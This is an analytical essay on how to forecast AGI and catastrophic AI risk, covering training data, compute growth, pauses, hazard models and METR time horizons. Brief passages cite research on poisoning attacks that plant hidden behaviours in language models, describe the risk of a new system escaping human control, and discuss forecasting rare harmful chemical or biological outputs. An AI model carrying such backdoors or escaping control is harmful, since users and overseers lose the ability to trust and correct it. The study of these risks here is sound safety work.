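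### Small models trained on a lot of text

Since 2022 developers have gone far past 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this deliberately, because a small model that has seen a lot of text is cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that data per active parameter in openly released models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are the active ones.)

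The rise in tokens per parameter largely explains why datasets have grown faster than the square-root rule predicts. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which under the rule implies that data grows by √5, or 2.2-fold. If tokens per parameter also rise 3.1-fold a year, data should grow by √(5 × 3.1), or 3.9-fold, which is close to the 3.7-fold growth that Epoch AI observes.

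The table compares several models. For those from 2026, the compute figure is six times the active parameters times the tokens seen in pretraining.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 trillion | 2 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1 × 10^25 | 33 trillion | 670 |
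| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 2 × 10^24 | 15.1 trillion | 640 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B (2026) | 5 × 10^23 | 22 trillion | 5,800 |

The smaller K2-Horizon model used about as much compute as Chinchilla but 16 times as much data. It was also trained on more text than its family's 375-billion-parameter flagship, which used about four times as much compute. On a data axis, the smaller model's failure to be AGI is therefore stronger evidence than the flagship's. This is a serious defect in the axis, because the smaller model's developers intended it for consumer hardware and nobody expected it to come closer to AGI than the flagship.

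How overtrained a model is depends on whether one counts all its parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Its training set contains about 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per parameter when all are counted, which is close to the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for models that use all their parameters.

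### Repeated text, synthetic text and practice tasks

Repeating a text adds to the count of training tokens but teaches the model less each time. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, cite experiments suggesting that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. They use five as their upper limit, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of inefficient passes through the data.

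The value of synthetic text is harder to estimate. A model can rewrite one document in several forms, which adds tokens but few new facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, includes prompts for rewriting a scientific text as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence on training with synthetic text as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can become less varied and less realistic, but the method has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nearly half of K2-Horizon's main training set is synthetic, so forecasters can no longer treat synthetic text as a minor addition.

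A count of pretraining tokens, like pretraining loss, does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) started from an existing model and trained teams of AI agents in 147 practice environments. Their average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps.

Including practice data in the total requires choosing a unit. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of tasks, the number of environments in which a model attempts them, and the number of attempts at each task in each environment. They gave two copies of one model the same number of practice tokens and the same compute but divided the data differently among the three, and the copies' success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

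He and colleagues also varied each quantity separately. For an 8-billion-parameter model practising mathematics and code, their fitted curves imply that ten times as many environments would remove about 61% of the avoidable loss, which they calculate from the success rate. Ten times as many tasks would remove 45%, and ten times as many attempts 22%. The ranking was the same in all 21 settings they tried, but the models were small and the researchers do not claim that the exact values apply elsewhere. A forecast based on a tenfold increase in practice data is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether environments, tasks or attempts increase.

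### What happens when the text runs out

If datasets grew 3.7-fold a year for another ten years, their size would increase by 5.7 orders of magnitude, and the rule would give a 35% chance of AGI instead of 22%. But the largest dataset would then contain about 2 × 10^19 tokens, far more than people have written.

Villalobos and colleagues, in an updated version of their paper, estimate how much public human text developers could use. They start with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and arrive at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use, and allow for some repetition in training. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarises the update, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval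 from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

If past trends continued, developers would first train on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Training on five times the best number of tokens per parameter would bring this forward by about a year. Private messages and social media posts could delay it by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and much of the text is low quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, well below even the low estimate of the stock, so the published totals are not evidence that human text has already run out.

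The rule t/(T + t) assumes that the axis goes on forever, which is a problem when the supply of human text is limited. Going from 41 trillion tokens to the limit of 300 trillion is an increase of about 0.9 orders of magnitude. The rule therefore gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before human text runs out (0.9/11.4) and assigns the other 92% to amounts of text that don't exist.

A forecaster who uses human text as the axis must decide separately what happens if developers use all of it and AGI still hasn't arrived. Suppose that in 2020, when GPT-3 had trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, a forecaster gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving before the largest dataset reached 300 trillion, with 20% for each of the three tenfold increases in between. The forecaster also gave a 30% chance to AGI arriving later by other means and 10% to its never arriving. Each tenfold increase without AGI eliminates one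 of the 20% shares, and the forecaster scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 100%.

| Largest dataset so far, without AGI | AGI before text runs out | AGI later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 trillion tokens | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 30 trillion tokens | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 300 trillion tokens | 0% | 75% | 25% |

Once the text has run out, the forecaster still gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving but needs years, compute or some other variable to say when, because data volume no longer increases. If a forecaster had put the whole 100% before the limit, the updating formula would give them zero divided by zero, because they had ruled out reaching the limit without AGI.

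Running out of human text, unlike passing the deadline in the 1,000-day example, is no reason to think that the event will never happen, since developers could keep adding compute, practice tasks and synthetic text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. An axis that includes synthetic text therefore has no comparable limit, but it counts a lot of text that may not improve a model at all.

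### Whether volume is what matters

A token count gives the same weight to a token from a physics textbook as to one from an advertisement. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model did best after researchers discarded half of its deduplicated web text. On a data axis, that improvement would appear as a decrease.

For forecasts of AI able to cause a catastrophe, a small part of the data may matter more than the total. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering out a small part of the training text removed dangerous biological knowledge from language models, and that this safeguard resisted later tampering. Removing even a tenth of all the text would move a model back by only 0.05 orders of magnitude on a data axis, whether that text was dangerous or harmless. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025)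 found that an attacker needs about the same number of malicious documents to plant a hidden behaviour in a model whether the training set contains 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

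## Turning compute or data into dates, and whether speed changes the total risk

A forecast spread over compute or data contains no dates. To get them, a forecaster multiplies the hazard on that axis by the speed at which developers move along it:

hazard per year = hazard per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year

Using data instead of compute makes no difference as long as data grows with the square root of compute.

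The table assumes, as before, an illustrative 10% chance of AGI per order of magnitude of training compute.

| Growth of the largest training run | Orders of magnitude a year | Chance of AGI each year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 0.70 | 7% | 52% |
| Threefold a year | 0.48 | 5% | 40% |
| 1.49-fold a year | 0.17 | 1.8% | 17% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Fivefold growth would continue the trend since 2020. Threefold growth would roughly match the growth in the world's stock of AI compute in 2025. The lowest positive rate is the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so it applies if spending on the largest training run stays constant.

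A forecaster who is unsure about growth should average the probabilities from each growth scenario. Someone who considers fivefold growth, constant spending and a complete halt equally likely gets a 23% chance of AGI within ten years. Averaging the orders of magnitude first would give 26%, which is too high because each additional order of magnitude raises the probability by less than the one before.

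### How long fast growth can last

The fivefold annual growth in compute comes mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and better chips account for most of the rest. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $276 trillion in ten years, more than twice the world's annual output. Even with the fourfold annual growth in compute used in the earlier 22% forecast, it would cost about $19 trillion.

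Within a few years, the supply of chips may limit how fast leading AI companies can add computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world total, because OpenAI was taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and continuing to grow fourfold a year would require the world to more than double its investment in AI hardware every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

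The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further no longer makes economic sense. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Adding power also takes time, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. If its forecast for 2027 means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

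Growth could therefore plausibly be fast at first and then slow. Three years of fivefold growth a year, followed by seven years of 1.49-fold growth a year, would add 3.3 orders of magnitude. The chance of AGI within ten years would then be 29%, with the first three years contributing 20 percentage points. The repaired rule gives 14% for the same growth, close to the 12.5% it gives when applied to elapsed years.

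### What a compute slowdown would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a similar conversion for capability. It forecasts the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that agents complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

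In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an efficiency multiplier A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's compute, and F is a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total research compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

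Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. They do not consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the curve seems to flatten at the top.

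The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for later milestones because developers reach the early ones before growth slows. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

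The forecast assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%. AI systems that do research could change the forecast much more, but the model assumes they cannot speed up progress without additional compute. In its own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow progress only somewhat and AI research to be substantially automated once time horizons reached tens of hours.

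Recent evidence favours METR's view. According to Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI's help to researchers caused about 80% of the speed-up, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, but even that is hard to reconcile with the assumption that only more compute can speed up progress. Slower growth in compute could therefore delay these milestones by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

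### If risk is proportional to compute

The conversion has so far used a constant hazard per order of magnitude. In an online discussion, one participant proposed instead that the risk at any moment is proportional to the amount of compute available, with an unknown coefficient. If compute C grows exponentially at rate g and the yearly hazard is kC, adding up the hazard gives

H = kC/g

The cumulative hazard, H, then grows as fast as compute. H is 0.105 at a cumulative risk of 10% and 2.3 at 90%, about 22 times as high. At fourfold annual growth, compute increases 22-fold in about 2.2 years. With the same growth but a constant hazard per order of magnitude, H rises linearly over time, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 21 times as long as reaching 10% did. If each order of magnitude carries a 10% chance, going from 10% to 90% takes about 35 years.

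The participant assumed that compute follows Moore's law. If that means doubling every two years, going from 10% to 90% takes about nine years. He concluded that it hardly matters whether someone gives 10% or 90% for 2040, because either way the end comes in the 2040s. This is a little overstated, since a forecaster at 90% in 2040 would have reached 50% around 2036.

On this theory, a safe past gives very little reassurance about the future. With fourfold annual growth, each year adds three times as much hazard as all previous years combined. If the total risk up to now has been 1%, the risk is 3% in the coming year, 11% in the year after and 38% in the third.

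The curve rises this steeply only if the forecaster knows both the growth rate and the coefficient, k. Another participant objected that a forecaster should average over many possible growth rates, which flattens the curve. Uncertainty about k flattens it too. At fourfold annual growth, making k ten times smaller delays the whole curve by 1.7 years, so if k could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, the dangerous two years could fall anywhere within about a decade. Spreading the probability evenly over those six orders of magnitude produces nearly the same forecast as spreading it evenly over the logarithm of compute. The proposal is therefore more informative about how suddenly the danger would arrive than about when it would arrive.

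### State risks and step risks

If slower compute growth delays AGI, the total risk of a catastrophe may or may not fall, depending on whether it is a state risk or a step risk. Bostrom appears to have originated this distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A state risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

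Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put the distinction into mathematics. Suppose that the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A, and that technology advances at speed Ȧ. The cumulative hazard can be added up over time or over technology levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The probability of survival is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over time. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves X. If crossing a dangerous range takes ten years at a hazard of 2% a year, the risk is 18%. Crossing it in five years lowers the risk to 9.5%.

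For step risk, they let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = cA^α Ȧ^ζ, so X = ∫ cA^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Here c is a constant, α describes whether more advanced technologies are more dangerous, and ζ describes the effect of speed. If ζ is 1, each advance carries a fixed risk whenever it happens, so speed doesn't change the total risk. Going faster is safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if ζ is above 1. It might be above 1 because several new technologies are harder to handle at once than in sequence. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles X.

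These integrals use the same change of variable as relabelling an axis, but a change of speed produces a different history, not the same history in different units. The forecaster must therefore say which hazard would stay the same in that new history. Someone who applies 10% per order of magnitude to both fast and slow growth has assumed a ζ of 1, while someone who applies a fixed yearly hazard at each level of technology has assumed a state risk. These two forecasters can agree on every date in the expected future and still disagree about whether to slow down.

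Misuse of existing models is closest to a state risk. While models that can help terrorists are available and defences are weak, each year gives people more time to misuse them. The danger that a newly trained system escapes human control is closer to a step risk, because it depends on building and deploying that system. Many harms combine the two, since a model that is deployed safely may remain available for misuse for years.

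### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress will often make long-term survival more likely. Their argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and quickly enough for X to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. They expect the hazard to fall because richer societies give up more consumption for safety, so risk first rises with technology and then declines. Stopping permanently at a risky level of technology would also make a catastrophe certain in the state-risk model, because the hazard would persist.

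Even on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumptions, the benefit of speed can be small. In their main simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of survival from today, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. They assume in this simulation that governments balance safety against consumption optimally. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result, and cite work arguing that actual policy is far from optimal.

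A more important limitation for AI is that the result applies only when everything that affects risk speeds up together. In the paper's counterexample, technology grows as (1 + t)^k while independent safety measures reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)^−2, whatever technology does. If k is 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is 14%, but if k is 1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. Speeding up AI while institutions and safety research keep their old pace looks more like this counterexample than like the balanced acceleration the main argument requires.

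### Risk that grows with use

Neither training compute nor years measures how much people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the number of queries as the axis. If query i has a probability pᵢ of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one such output in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a problem, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a million queries have a 63% chance. Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so a test that finds no problem is very weak evidence that the problem won't occur in deployment.

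Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring the probability that a query produces the harmful output, even if that probability is low. They take the ten riskiest queries in the test set and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line predicts the probability for the riskiest query in a much larger set. In forecasts of dangerous chemical and biological instructions, they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time.

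On this axis, unlike the others, researchers can estimate the hazard before any failure has occurred. The estimate assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, which is doubtful when attackers learn from failed attempts. It also depends heavily on ten data points. The event being estimated is a harmful answer, so forecasting a catastrophe also requires the chance that someone acts on the answer and succeeds.

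### If danger follows compute but safety needs time

Proposals to slow AI down usually rely on both compute and elapsed time, since more compute brings the danger closer and more time allows people to prepare. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies would scale up slowly instead of racing. The essay argues that this would reduce problems such as loss of control and governments having too little time to make policy.

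Suppose that each order of magnitude of compute carries a 10% risk of catastrophe today, and that safety research halves this risk every five years. Crossing six orders of magnitude at fivefold annual growth takes 8.6 years and carries a total risk of 31%, compared with 47% if safety never improved. Covering half as many orders of magnitude each year lowers the total to 21%. A five-year pause followed by growth at the original speed causes a shorter delay but lowers the total to 17%, because developers cross none of the range while the risk per order of magnitude is highest.

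The benefit disappears if safety research depends on more capable models. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build AGI and before they deploy it widely, when researchers can study the actual system. In many of the cases he models, he recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years. An earlier pause would come when safety research is less productive.

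Waiting also exposes people to other dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs a constant background risk of extinction against a deployment risk that falls exponentially with time. If the background risk is b per year and the deployment risk shrinks at rate s, developers maximize the chance of surviving both by deploying when the deployment risk has fallen to b/(b + s). With a background risk of 0.1% per year and a deployment risk shrinking by 10% a year, that threshold is about 1%, which takes 30 years to reach if the deployment risk starts at 20%.

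Bostrom's waits are shorter because he counts the life expectancy of people alive today, who would otherwise die of ordinary causes. He uses an average remaining lifespan of 40 years, which amounts to a 2.5% annual risk of death. With b set to 2.5%, the formula gives 20%, so there would be no reason to wait. The choice of axis can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose survival matters.

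The table shows what a five-year pause in larger training runs would do under different assumptions about the hazard.

| What the hazard depends on | Risk during the pause | Risk of crossing the same range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at each level of technology | Continues at the current level's rate | Unchanged |
| Each order of magnitude of training compute | None | Unchanged |
| Each order of magnitude of effective compute | Continues as algorithms improve | Lower, because part of the range is already behind |
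| Number of queries | Continues with use | Depends on later use |
| Training compute, with safety halving the risk every five years | None | Roughly halved |

*My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. A pause that banned larger training runs might therefore remove less than half of that progress if researchers kept all their compute for experiments.

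The table also assumes that developers resume at their old speed. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, and that AI could then advance explosively when the pause ends. In the example with safety research, suppose that developers cross the six orders of magnitude twice as fast after the five-year pause, and that doubling the speed doubles the hazard of each order of magnitude (ζ = 2). The total risk is then 38%, higher than the 31% without a pause.

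## Which variable has predicted progress better in past data

Whether a pause in training would delay dangerous AI depends partly on whether progress follows compute or continues with time regardless of compute. Economists and engineers have long had a similar disagreement about manufactured goods. Some expect a product's cost to fall by a steady percentage each year, while others expect this to happen each time the total number ever made doubles. Researchers can test both expectations because many products have long records of cost and output.

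### Calendar time against cumulative production

Under a general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, in which they picked an earlier year, fitted each formula to the data before it, and predicted later costs. They then measured the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

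Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close. The errors from Moore's law grew slightly faster with the length of the forecast, and this difference was borderline statistically significant. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When the cost forecast from one law was too high, the forecast from the other was usually too high by a similar amount.

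Even this small margin overstates the practical advantage of Wright's law. The hindcasts used actual production figures, but a real forecaster would have to predict production too. Similarly, forecasters who use compute to predict AI progress have to predict compute first.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cost falls at a rate m and cumulative production x grows at a rate g:

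cost = B e^(−mt), x = A e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

cost = B (x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. If costs fall at 10% a year (m) and production grows at 20% a year (g), the exponent is 0.5, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 29%. The two laws predict the same cost on every date unless the growth rate of production changes. If production began growing at 40% a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall at 20% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such a change to tell which law predicts better. They suspect that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over such periods.

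### When production broke from its trend

American factories in the Second World War provide the missing examples. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders for most equipment later levelled off or fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, chose this period partly because wartime orders depended mainly on the needs of the battlefield. In peacetime, lower prices lead people to buy more, so falling costs can cause rising production as well as result from it.

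Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car did not rise steadily with time. Ford began making the car in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and had cut output sharply by the next spring, while the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously.

Lafond and colleagues split the monthly change in cost c into a part that comes with time and a part that comes with experience, measured by cumulative production Z:

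change in log c = −a − b × (change in log Z)

In 152 records of aircraft, ships and vehicles, labour per unit fell by about 6.6% a month while cumulative production rose by about 20% a month. Each 1% rise in cumulative production was estimated to reduce labour per unit by 0.217%, so cumulative production explains about 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall and time explains the other 2.2. The analysis was repeated on two other sets of data.

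| Wartime data | Monthly fall | Share that comes with time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 records | 6.6% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 0.8% | 54% |

Both the earlier version and the published one, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), report that time and experience mattered about equally. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappears in those data if each branch of the army has its own time trend.

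"Time" in this analysis stands for everything that doesn't depend on a product's own output, such as ideas from other industries. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so they could not separate the effect of research. Wartime factories also made mostly fixed designs, while AI developers change theirs constantly. An even split is therefore a poor estimate for AI. But the wartime data are evidence against attributing all progress to one variable, which Whitfill and colleagues come close to doing in their forecast of a compute slowdown.

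### Release date against training compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison for AI in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used the scores of 38 language models on six general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the next. They counted errors only for frontier models, defined as those that beat every earlier model or, when compute was the variable, every model trained with less compute.

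Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, such as Elo or PC-1, and then converted it into a score. Elo is a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

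| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 as an intermediate measure predicted progress best. Without an intermediate measure, compute predicted slightly better than release date, but a gap of 0.6 points means little with so few frontier models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are also weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

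Release date did much worse in a separate test that included models behind the frontier, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 10.2 for compute. Developers release small and large models in the same month, so they can't be distinguished by date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date is informative about the frontier because it reflects both better algorithms and larger training runs. Those trends were fairly steady in the years the models came from, so this test has the same weakness as the comparison of Moore's and Wright's laws.

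Their compute figures also left out reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering, though they did adjust for models trained on unusually large amounts of text.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three AI agent benchmarks that the backtest had not covered. They used release date and Elo, partly because most leading developers no longer disclose training compute. They expected agents to solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, if developers put effort into the agents' tools and instructions. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

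Agents have since exceeded the more cautious forecasts. METR (2026) reported in January that relatively few tasks in its enlarged suite, which draws on RE-Bench, were still too hard for the newest models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has become the best-known trend in AI capability by release date. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each AI model, relating the probability p of success to the human time t:

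log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons against the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates the horizons without using the dates, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. However, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes how METR fits the line as if each estimated horizon were exact.

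The trend has continued and sped up. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, when METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about ten hours by September 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, roughly four times as long. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, so the horizon grows tenfold a year instead of just over threefold. METR had already noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, so a forecaster who relied on the more recent data would have done better.

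The record for compute used in a single training run did not rise between July 2025 and late 2026, so a forecast based only on that record would have predicted no improvement. A forecast based on release date would also have predicted too little improvement, but it would have been closer. This period is AI's closest equivalent to the wartime break in production, and it is evidence against using the size of the largest run as the independent variable, though not against using total compute, which kept growing.

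### What a doubling of the horizon measures

The longest horizons are the hardest to estimate. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it then used. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and the human completion times for them are estimates.

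Even a reliable horizon of a week would not mean that AI could do a week's work in every job. METR's earlier tasks were mostly software problems that a computer could mark, and the people it timed had little background knowledge of each problem, much like new employees. Models still do worse when success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

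Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve also predicted success on held-out data better than METR's did.

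The cube factory problem applies here too. A forecaster who spreads risk evenly over doublings of the time horizon treats every doubling as equally risky, but some doublings reflected much smaller gains in ability than others.

### Measured capability as an axis

A forecaster could nevertheless use the time horizon, or another measure of capability, instead of years, compute or data. A system's ability to cause a catastrophe presumably depends on what it can do, however its developers achieved it. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, PC-1 also predicted benchmark scores better than compute or date did when the forecaster already knew PC-1's value, with an error of 6.8 points.

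Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combines many tests and so covers more than software. But as Nguyen and Fithian note, its units are harder to interpret than hours of human work. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models compared, and PC-1 stops rising once models reach full marks on all its benchmarks.

A forecaster who uses a measure of capability also has to forecast that measure to get a date. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the time horizon carries a 10% chance that AI able to cause a catastrophe arrives. The chance over the next year is then 17% if the time horizon doubles every seven months and 30% if it doubles every 3.6 months. To choose between these figures, the forecaster needs a trend over years or compute, and so still has to decide which of those variables to use.

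METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up about twofold, which shows how unstable a trend over time can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up in capabilities. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

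*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models do more research, which produces still more capable models. If that loop is strong, forecasts based on past growth in capability will underestimate future growth. However, Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could plausibly weaken the loop later.

### Age or time in study

Medical researchers who follow patients until an illness or death choose whether to measure time from each person's birth or from the day that person joined the study. Chalise, Chicken and McGee (2015), in *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis*, compared the two choices in 54 groups of people, among whom 14,156 died of coronary heart disease. For each group, they estimated how strongly blood pressure raised the risk of dying from it.

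Using age instead of time in study changed the estimate significantly in 40 of the 54 groups. In five groups, the analysis by age implied that higher blood pressure was protective. But this analysis treated people as if researchers had observed them since birth. When Chalise and colleagues counted each person only from the age they joined the study, the estimates differed significantly in three groups. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of starting point. That choice also matters for a forecaster who has to decide whether to count years without AGI from 1956 or 2000.

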